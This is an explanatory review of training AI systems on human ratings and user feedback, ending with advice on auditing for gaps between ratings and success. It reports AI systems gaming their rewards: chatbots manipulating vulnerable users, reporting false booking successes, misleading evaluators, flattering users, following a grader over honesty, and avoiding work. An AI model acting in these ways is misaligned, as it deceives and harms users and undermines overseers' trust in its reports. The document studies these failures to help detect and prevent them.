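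The result depends on the normal distribution, under which very large errors are extremely rare. An output with a rating of 10 could have a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or a quality of 0 and an error of 10. With normal errors, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely, so an exceptional rating is good evidence of exceptional quality.

Some errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge values are rare but not vanishingly so. A bug in a reward model might produce such errors, for example by giving an enormous score to a strange string of characters. A standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution is the Cauchy, whose density falls off roughly as 1/error². With Cauchy errors, an output rated 10 is about 70,000 times as likely to have a quality of 0 and an error of 10 as a quality of 5 and an error of 5, so it is probably an ordinary output with a large error.

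The best-rated of 100 outputs now has an expected quality of only about 0.06, barely better than a random pick. As the number of outputs increases, the winning rating keeps growing, but the winner's expected quality falls back towards zero.

Rating errors that the agent can learn to cause can do harm even when they are not heavy-tailed. Suppose a change to an answer can add either 1 point of quality or 3 points of undeserved appeal, and each point raises the rating equally. Training for ratings then favours the undeserved appeal. Asking more people does not help if the same trick works on all of them. The agent cannot learn to exploit random errors, because they do not consistently favour any kind of answer.

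### Learning from a corrupted reward channel

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied how much an agent can learn when the reward it observes may differ from the true reward. They added a corruption function to an ordinary Markov decision process. In each state, this function turns the true reward, a number from 0 to 1, into the reward the agent observes. They measured performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the truth.

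If nothing limits how rewards can be corrupted, every agent does badly in some world. Their theorem states that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. To prove it, they pair each world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are the same. The agent cannot tell which world it is in, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so a higher reward in one means a lower reward in the other.

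The theorem is less damaging to human reward than it sounds, because it allows ratings with no connection to the truth. Everitt and colleagues themselves call it unsurprising. Their next result is more worrying, because it assumes a much easier problem. It assumes that at most a fixed number of states, q, can be corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that many states have a high true reward.

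Even then, if two or more states may be corrupt, an agent that maximises observed reward will earn close to the least possible true reward in some problems. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can fail just as badly, because it comes to prefer whichever observed value seems to indicate the best state, and a corrupt state may display that value.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true reward despite corrupt readings if it observes each state's reward from a place known to be reliable, or from more than 2q places, so that corrupt readings are always in the minority. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't check a reading that is falsely high. A careful supervisor who judges situations from outside them could provide that check. But the proof applies better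 to faulty sensors than to faulty judgement, since a supervisor's wrong belief may corrupt the readings from every place.

They also propose an agent that optimises less hard. It finds all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, chooses one at random and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the other assumptions hold, its average regret is at most 0.06 per step.

The experiment used programmed rewards on a grid of 25 tiles, with no human raters. One faulty tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and the good tiles were worth 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard Q-learning agent observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true average was 0.01. The randomising agent, with its threshold at 0.8, also observed 0.92, but its true average was 0.77. With only one good tile, its true average fell to 0.05, far below the 0.45 it would have earned by choosing evenly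 between that tile and the faulty one.

In all these results, the corruption is fixed. Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when the agent's own actions can change the corruption, as a chatbot's can when it talks to the person rating it.

### Training chatbots on simulated thumbs

Companies are interested in training on users' reactions because these are free to collect and may help to personalise a product. Williams and colleagues wanted to know what a chatbot would learn from such training if some users rated harmful replies highly.

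Their ratings came from language models rather than people. A model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In most settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, served as both the user and the chatbot. The researchers marked the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations with a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth with a thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising. The main experiments used no other reward.

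| Setting | What the user wants | What the chatbot learned to do | Average rating before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as drug use or theft | Encourage the habit | 4.3 → 8.6 |
| Booking-assistance | A ticket, room or table, but the booking tool always fails | Report a false success, or steer the user away from booking | 2.9 → 8.3 |
| Action-advice | Advice on whether to try something harmful | Play down the dangers, so that more users go ahead | 8.4 → 9.5 |
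| Political-questions | An opinion on a political topic | Agree with the user, however extreme the view | 6.8 → 9.6 |

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved properly, except in some Action-advice conversations. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds, although the researchers never supplied examples of them. One trained chatbot told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. Similar behaviour emerged in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 models.

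The habits also spread between settings. A chatbot trained only on Action-advice consistently told users in the booking setting that their bookings had succeeded. Its average rating there was 7.7, nearly as high as the booking-trained chatbot's.

### Two users in a hundred

Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation wants encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with a mixed population. Vulnerable users gave high ratings for encouragement, while the rest gave them for sound advice. Each user had a short profile, similar to the notes some chatbots keep between conversations, that described the vulnerable users as easily led and the others as independent.

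Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the other 98% properly. In one demonstration, two users named Mateo had the same history and asked for the same help with their anger, but one was independent and the other suggestible. The chatbot helped the independent Mateo look for the causes of his outbursts, but told the suggestible one to yell at his staff and family more often.

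Training produced this split because distinguishing the groups raised the chatbot's ratings from both. A chatbot trained entirely on vulnerable users averaged only 1.4 with ordinary users. The one trained on the 2% mixture rose from an average of 6.8 to 7.1 with ordinary users and from 4.3 to 6.5 with vulnerable users.

A chatbot can easily pick out vulnerable users when their profiles call them gullible, so the researchers tried weaker clues, with half the users vulnerable. In one version, the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned the pattern even faster. In others, it had only the conversation to go on. When users' opening messages were subtly different or identical, but the chatbot had a second turn in which to observe them, about 75% of conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

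Standard tests could easily miss such a chatbot. On a test of toxic language, 12% of prompts drew at least one toxic completion before training, and 10% did after training with the 2% mixture. The chatbot's scores on two tests of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, also hardly changed. The test prompts contained no signs that the user was vulnerable.

### Remedies that helped little or backfired

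Williams and colleagues first tried adding two public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies to the training data. This barely reduced the harm in therapy-talk, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the test results, with the therapy-talk chatbot's toxicity figure falling to 4%, well below where it had started. A developer relying on that test would have thought the chatbot had become safer.

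They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before those conversations could count as good examples. They tried a plain instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Some versions reduced the harm, but none was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from learning to report false successes, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is arguably worse for oversight, because a user with a false reservation finds out when she arrives at the restaurant, while a user who has lost interest may never find out that anything went wrong. The researchers had told the veto model that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them counted as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

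In therapy-talk the veto failed for a different reason. It detected harmful conversations well, and by the end it was rejecting nearly all of them, yet the chatbot kept getting worse. A shorter online account of the work, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests that the chatbot extrapolated from the conversations that passed, in which slightly more indulgent replies had earned higher ratings than slightly firmer ones. Training then made it more indulgent than anything in the remaining data. If this is right, removing every harmful example is not enough, because rating differences among the acceptable ones can still train the chatbot towards harm.

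Letting the chatbot reason in writing before it replied was no safeguard. Although its training had never involved written reasoning, the chatbot almost always used it to justify the behaviour that had earned high ratings. In a case where thousands of doctors agreed that methamphetamine would kill the user, one chatbot concluded in its reasoning that the doctors were wrong.

### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

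The simulation makes exploitation easy in several ways. The booking tool never works. In Action-advice, users who take the harmful step always enjoy it. Vulnerable users reward encouragement consistently, whereas real people hesitate, forget to rate and press the wrong button. The researchers could also rank every conversation by a precise score, while a company gets thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from only the minority of users who click. A language model also judged most of the harm.

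Williams and colleagues reply that the simulated users only have to resemble some real ones. Since 2% was enough, few real users would need to rate a chatbot highly for agreeing with them or for giving them good news they cannot check, and it is hard to believe that almost nobody does. The online account adds that the number of vulnerable users may matter more than their share, because a model needs enough examples to learn a pattern. For a product with 100 million users, 0.1% would be 100,000 people.

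This defence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm if some users give such ratings and the chatbot can recognise those users. They don't measure how many users give such ratings, how much noise would hide the pattern, or how often a trained product would cause harm. Williams and colleagues say that measuring this would require real usage. They did not test real users because repeated rounds of training and deployment would be expensive and exposing people to these conversations could be unethical.

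The simulation may also understate some risks. The researchers tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and did not increase the harm much. Better algorithms might find slower ways to influence people, which two-turn conversations are too short to allow.

### Convincing people in three minutes

Wen and colleagues had real people judge the finished models, but not train them live. The team trained small language models on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

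The researchers trained one reward model for the questions on people's ratings of individual answers and arguments, and another on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' replies. For programming, the reward came from a program that checked only whether the code passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because a pilot study showed that people mostly judged code by writing a few simple tests.

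They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Training signal | Change in share of outputs approved | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs approved |
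|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Comparisons of replies | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Program with two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. After training on ratings, people's verdicts were worse than coin tosses.

Evaluators checking programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the model was trained than before. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of those tests. They were also harder to read, with tangled loops and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied even more on testing. In one case, the evaluator's tests found errors only in the untrained model's program, although it passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. When answering questions,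 the trained models still invented evidence, but it was more relevant and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves.

The time limit probably explains some of the errors, but it doesn't explain how the models learned to be convincing, since the people whose ratings trained the first reward model had no time limit. The models had also never received feedback from the evaluators they misled, so what worked on the reward models and simple tests also worked on new people.

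As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the answer or program was correct. Correctness improved, while people's approval rose only slightly or fell. Wrong outputs were also less convincing than those from models trained on the flawed signals. A broken training procedure therefore probably did not cause the main result. The study covers two tasks and models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. More capable models might improve more in correctness from the same signals.

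### When a model follows its grader

The chatbots in these experiments learned particular behaviours that raters liked. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader wants and doing that. The two are hard to tell apart because both earn high scores during training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. The signal came from an automated grader, not human ratings. The researchers used saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

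They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then took a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish the work.

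| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers' wishes would break the promise more often in the second column, where the leadership wants the task completed. Both versions broke it less often there, and the difference was much larger for the late version. That version had already been breaking the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. They showed that it would become honest if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

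The researchers also used trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the models increasingly followed the grader when it disagreed with users, leadership or European law, though the increase was clear in some tests and doubtful in others. The models' choices changed little when the disagreement did not involve the grader, which suggests that they had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

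Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party, but in three of four tests it wrongly indicated that the model trained to please users slightly preferred the grader. That model had learned its role least well, and the model it was built from already leaned towards the grader, so the error may come from the test case. It is still a reason to be cautious about small differences.

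It is an open question whether human ratings would have the same effect. An automated code grader applies stable rules, so what it rewards may be easier to learn than what many inconsistent people reward. If a model did learn to follow its raters' preferences in general, good ratings would be poor evidence of how it behaves when it predicts that nobody will rate it.

### When imperfect ratings still improve behaviour

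Imperfect ratings can still be useful. In the normal example, half of the variation in ratings was error, yet the best-rated of 100 outputs was still much better than a random one. Kreutzer and colleagues' translation system improved when trained on ratings that people hardly agreed on. Wen and colleagues' models became more misleading, but their correctness did not fall sharply.

A short calculation shows when a rating helps. Suppose that one training step makes each kind of output more common in proportion to how far its rating exceeds the average. Average quality then changes by

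step size × covariance of rating and quality

The covariance between ratings and quality is positive if higher-rated outputs tend to be better, even if many individual ratings are wrong. But it depends on the outputs the agent currently produces, so training can change its sign.

Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of answer. Careless answers have a quality and a rating of 0. Careful answers have a quality and a rating of 2. Faked answers, which look impressive but are wrong, have a quality of −1 and a rating of 3.

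| Stage | Careless, careful and faked answers | Average rating | Average quality | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50%, 49%, 1% | 1.01 | 0.97 | +0.95 |
| Middle | 0%, 90%, 10% | 2.1 | 1.7 | −0.27 |
| Late | 0%, 10%, 90% | 2.9 | −0.7 | −0.27 |

Early in training, the ratings mostly separate careful answers from careless ones, so training on them improves the chatbot. Once the careless answers are gone, the remaining difference in ratings is between careful answers and faked ones, and the faked ones score higher, even though the raters haven't changed their standards. The average rating rises throughout, so someone has to check quality separately to know when to stop training.

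Imperfect ratings are therefore most useful when the agent is still making mistakes that people can easily recognise, and when fooling the rater is harder than doing the work. Limiting how hard the agent optimises and collecting new ratings as its behaviour changes also help. New ratings correct a reward model's errors on unfamiliar outputs, but they would not have fixed the chatbot in the table, because its raters preferred faked answers from the start.

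Atari Bowling, where the agent could not fake the number of fallen pins, met most of these conditions.

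## Training on the ratings of a product's users

Most trainers in live experiments knew they were teaching and watched the agent closely. A product's users want something from it, such as a recipe or a working program, and few rate what they get. Because there are so many users, companies can still collect far more ratings than a laboratory could, at almost no cost.

Ratings from a product's users are harder to interpret. Most outputs get no rating, and because users choose whether to rate, the raters' opinions may not match those of other users. Users are also seldom trying to teach the agent, and a heart under a message may only mean thanks or goodbye.

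The product also affects who is left to rate it. Suppose half of a chatbot's users approve of 80% of its flattering replies and the other half approve of 20%, so average approval is 50%. If half of the second group get annoyed and leave, approval rises to 60%, although the replies are the same and nobody has changed their mind.

Companies still have a good reason to want users' reactions, because users notice faults that automated judges miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had language models revise faulty replies from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the rate of successful fixes by 16% to 27%. When a model had failed to improve a reply without the complaint, a strong language model acting as judge often could not identify the properly corrected version. These complaints were written, so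 they could describe the fault, whereas a thumbs-down shows only that the user was unhappy.

### Cobot and its 254 raters

Cobot spent most of its time in LambdaMOO's Living Room, a public chat room that usually held between five and twenty users. Isbell and colleagues first reported its training in 2001, and *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) gave a fuller account.

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, bring up sports or politics in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or start a "roll call" in one of two ways. A roll call was a popular word game there in which someone announced a feeling and everyone who shared it joined in.

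Users could type a command to reward or punish Cobot at any time, and the algorithm credited the rating to the latest of these actions. It also counted gestures such as hugging and spanking as weaker ratings, since people already used them on Cobot. Some of this feedback went to the wrong action. For example, a user who rewarded Cobot for answering a question well was unknowingly rewarding whichever of the nine actions came before the answer.

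Cobot's designers trained a separate policy for each user on that user's ratings alone, and Cobot acted on a mixture of the policies of the users in the room. The designers expected a few people to give most of the ratings and did not want those people's tastes to determine how Cobot treated everyone.

In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and users gave feedback on only 3,171 of them (5%). Of the 254 people who gave feedback, 218 rated 20 actions or fewer and 15 rated 50 or more. One woman, whom the researchers call User M, rated 594, nearly a fifth of the rated actions.

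User M liked roll calls, and her policy came to choose them 99% of the time, compared with 22% for random choice. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, and that user's policy chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice. When either user came in, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that person's preferences. For most users, though, the policy stayed close to random because they had given too few ratings or shown no consistent preference.

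Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues argued that this was not a sign of failure, because people get bored with features they once enjoyed and satisfied users stop giving feedback. As evidence for the second explanation, they cited Users M and S, who rated less often even though Cobot had learned what they liked. But someone who had grown tired of roll calls might also have stopped rating them, so the evidence doesn't distinguish satisfaction from boredom.

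Cobot's developers concluded that average reward was a poor measure of success, and instead compared each policy with the ratings used to train it. A close match shows that the algorithm learned from the ratings, but not that people enjoyed the room more. Some users complained that Cobot had made it noisier.

### Who leaves a rating

A company that pools everyone's ratings lacks the protection of Cobot's separate policies. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) argue that people click thumbs up or down when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. They cite a deployed language model whose ratings implied that 34% of interactions were satisfactory. The corrected estimate was 83%, but nobody had checked every interaction.

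Ratings alone cannot show what share of a chatbot's replies were good, because satisfied and dissatisfied users may click at different rates. Suppose a chatbot sends 100,000 replies and receives 340 thumbs up and 660 thumbs down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, 34% of the replies were good. If 0.41% of satisfied users and 3.9% of dissatisfied users click, the same counts mean that about 83% were good.

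Morandi and Viswanathan propose sorting conversations by topic, estimating quality within each topic, and weighting the topics by how common they are among all conversations. They tested this on simulated clicks, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. Their best method, which used rough outside knowledge of how often people leave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, while methods without that knowledge were off by 22 to 33.

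Selection bias harms training when the chance of a rating depends on something the agent can change, such as its tone or whether it ends the conversation. But if dissatisfied users were nine times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating, whatever the reply, better replies would still get a higher share of thumbs up, and an agent would still learn to prefer them.

### Training a model to earn hearts

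Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of messages get one. Han and colleagues chose this signal over thumbs up partly because it correlated more strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week.

The researchers trained a reward model called P[Love] to predict whether a message would get a heart. They used a million messages, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Hearts are rare, so they oversampled messages with hearts to make up 10% of the examples. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example. Unlike TAMER, which ignores a lack of feedback, P[Love] therefore treats a message that a user enjoyed but didn't react to the same as one the user hated.

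P[Love] could still predict how users in general would respond. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn Love reactions, the average P[Love] score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions when real users tried them. But P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom send a Love reaction to a chatbot that refuses their request.

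Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, both learned from expert annotators' judgements. The weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In each round the model wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one.

| | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
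|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions from real users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. The 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may have written many of them.

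The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also learned to say goodbye. People often send a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, but their figures suggest that it began at the lower weight of 0.1. At that weight, "bye" was almost three times as common as in the baseline. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

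The helpfulness reward did not prevent this because each of the three rewards scored replies to its own set of prompts, so a needless goodbye in reply to a prompt from the Love set was never scored for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a reply for being likely to get a heart only if it also scores well on helpfulness. They did not test this. They chose hearts because hearts were linked with continued use, but they give no figures on whether the new versions kept more users.

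### Keeping reactions out of the reward

Another Meta team was more cautious with users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons of replies. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

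In a small study these predictions mostly agreed with the annotators' preferences. Even so, the team judged them unsuitable as a direct reward, for several reasons:

- Users often skip the thumb on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model learns to prefer long answers to questions.
- They tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
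- The proportion of positive reactions differs greatly between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.
- The model pays too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

The first two biases would lead a chatbot to ask fewer questions and say more goodbyes, as the Love-trained chatbots did. The first is also a credit-assignment problem, because a good clarifying question may be the reason the final answer deserves a thumbs-up, but only the answer gets credit for it.

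The results of version 12 made the team more careful about optimising any learned reward. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher in only 43.7%. In a week-long test with real users, the share of people using the characters hardly changed, but those who used them did so 2.9% less. Version 12 also used far more emojis.

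The team now aims to keep the first figure below 65%. It uses predicted reactions only to help rank candidate replies, and the best replies become training examples. Versions 13 to 15 raised usage again, but usage is itself a proxy. Nie and colleagues measured how often and how much people used the characters, which doesn't show whether the conversations helped them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

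OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It published no experiment that removed only the ratings reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

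OpenAI's usual automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

Users' response in OpenAI's trials was a weak check on this change, because the trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs up will tend to do well on a measure that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers were the only people in the process whose approval the model had not been trained to win.

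By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase and said it would announce even small updates.

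### When the reaction comes too soon

In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A company that tests push notifications can measure how short-term and long-term responses differ, because it can see both who reacts to a message at once and who later does what the message was for, such as buying something.

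*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a system on a large online marketplace that learned which of about five messages to send, using users' same-day reactions as its reward. Users who reacted the same day were more likely to convert, or take the step the company wanted. But the messages with the most same-day reactions tended to have the lowest conversion rates, with a correlation of about −0.8.

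Quick reactions can go with more purchases when comparing customers but fewer when comparing messages. Keen customers may react quickly and buy whichever message they get, while an enticing message may draw quick reactions from people who were never going to buy. The agent can choose only the message, so the correlation across messages matters. Counting reactions over a longer period made that correlation positive. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few messages, but the system had been learning from a reward that favoured messages with fewer purchases.

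Clicks can also reward made-up content. *PushGen* (2025), which describes a system that writes notifications for videos, reports that people click more when a message contains a celebrity's name or a specific number. It raises the concern that reinforcement learning would teach the model to invent such details. For now, the system uses its reward model only to choose among finished messages.

### Accepted and rejected code

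Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trained the model behind Tab on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day at the time.

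A programmer accepts a suggestion because she wants the code, not to rate it, and a rule turns her choice into a number. This removes much of the selection problem, because she accepts or declines nearly every suggestion she is shown.

Cursor wanted the model to stay quiet unless a suggestion had a reasonable chance of being useful. To illustrate the method, Jackson and colleagues give +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

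0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if p is above 25%. The expected reward is +0.15 when p is 40% and −0.15 when p is 10%. The designer can move the threshold by changing the two reward values. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Like COACH, the method changes the policy directly and needs reactions to the model's current behaviour. Cursor collects these reactions by releasing an updated model to its users. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

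The new model made 21% fewer code suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

### How Composer avoided bad marks

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. Cursor turned users' responses into rewards, updated the model, tested it and released it, as often as every five hours. In a comparison conducted on real users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

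Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad marks. One was to write invalid requests. Composer has to write a request in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid requests, and Composer learned to write them on tasks where it was likely to fail. A discarded example cannot reinforce the invalid request in it, but training made failed attempts less likely, and invalid requests probably gained some of the probability those attempts lost. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

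The other loophole was asking questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify instead. Some such questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage unnecessary ones, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

Tab's scheme gives doing nothing a score of zero because an unwanted suggestion is worse than none. Composer's users, however, have asked for work, so an agent that avoids it has failed them. Training for hearts had the opposite effect on Meta's chatbot, which learned to ask fewer questions. In both cases, how many questions the agent asked depended on how they affected its score rather than on how often users needed them.

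Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are more likely than simulated tests to expose such exploits, because people who need working code will notice when they don't get it. This is plausible for broken requests and missing edits, but less so for code that runs at first and fails a month later, since Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. Cursor also says it was its own monitoring that caught the drop in editing.

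### The cases side by side

| System | What users did | Reward | Gain | Harm | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobot | Typed rewards, punishments and gestures | Human reward alone | Matched a few keen users' tastes | A noisier room | Users complained |
| Meta's chatbot | Sent hearts | Mixed with helpfulness and safety | Up to 28% more hearts | Needless goodbyes, lower helpfulness | Researchers read replies and compared scores |
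| Meta's characters, version 12 | Chatted and reacted | Mixed, mainly annotators' preferences | None | More emojis, less use | A live test and a gap between two reward models |
| GPT-4o update | Gave thumbs up or down | Mixed with several others | Trial users liked it | Flattery, support for anger and impulse | Testers had doubts; use after release confirmed them |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted or rejected suggestions | User responses alone | 28% higher acceptance rate | None reported | – |
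| Cursor Composer | Kept or changed edits, sent follow-ups | Mixed over its whole training | More lasting edits, fewer complaints | Broken requests, avoided edits | Monitoring caught the avoided edits |

Only Cobot and Tab got all their reward from users, and Tab had already learned to predict code before this training. Both could do little harm, because Cobot chose among nine kinds of small talk and programmers could see Tab's code before accepting it. Their results are weak evidence of what would happen if a general chatbot were trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

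When a model trained on a mixture of rewards does well, it is hard to know how much the users' ratings contributed. Composer, for example, learned mainly in simulated coding environments, and Cursor trained a later version, Composer 2.5, on many artificial tasks with automatic tests as the reward. The gains from real users added to skills the model had already learned from other rewards.

The failures of a model trained on a mixture of rewards can be more informative, provided the ratings caused them. In Meta's experiment, the model said goodbye despite the other two rewards, and did so more often as the weight on hearts rose while everything else stayed the same. A model trained on hearts alone would probably say goodbye even more often, though Han and colleagues did not train one. The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so we can conclude only that thumbs ratings probably contributed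 to the flattery.

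## Checking for the gap between ratings and success, and narrowing it

Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was avoiding edits, but OpenAI did not catch GPT-4o's flattery in its release tests. Anyone who trains an agent on ratings needs a second measure of the work and has to check it often enough to act on the results.

### How to run an audit

1. Before training starts, write down what counts as success and how a checker will establish it. For a booking chatbot, success might mean that the restaurant really has the reservation.
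2. Draw a random sample of rated episodes and have checkers score them by that measure. The checkers should not see the ratings or know which version of the agent they are judging.
3. Repeat this with a new sample at regular points in training.
4. If ratings have risen and success has not, stop training and go back to an earlier version.

The checkers need better information than the raters had. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved up to 70% of the wrong answers they saw, so a second panel working under the same conditions would have confirmed the first panel's mistakes. If only one message in a thousand gets a reaction, as with Meta's hearts, the team should also check a sample of unrated episodes.

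The success measure has to stay out of training. If a designer uses it to filter training examples, or to pick the best of twenty saved versions of the agent, she is selecting for high scores on it, and it gradually becomes another proxy. It would be impractical as a training signal anyway, because confirming a reservation takes a phone call, and a team can make those calls for 200 episodes but not for two million.

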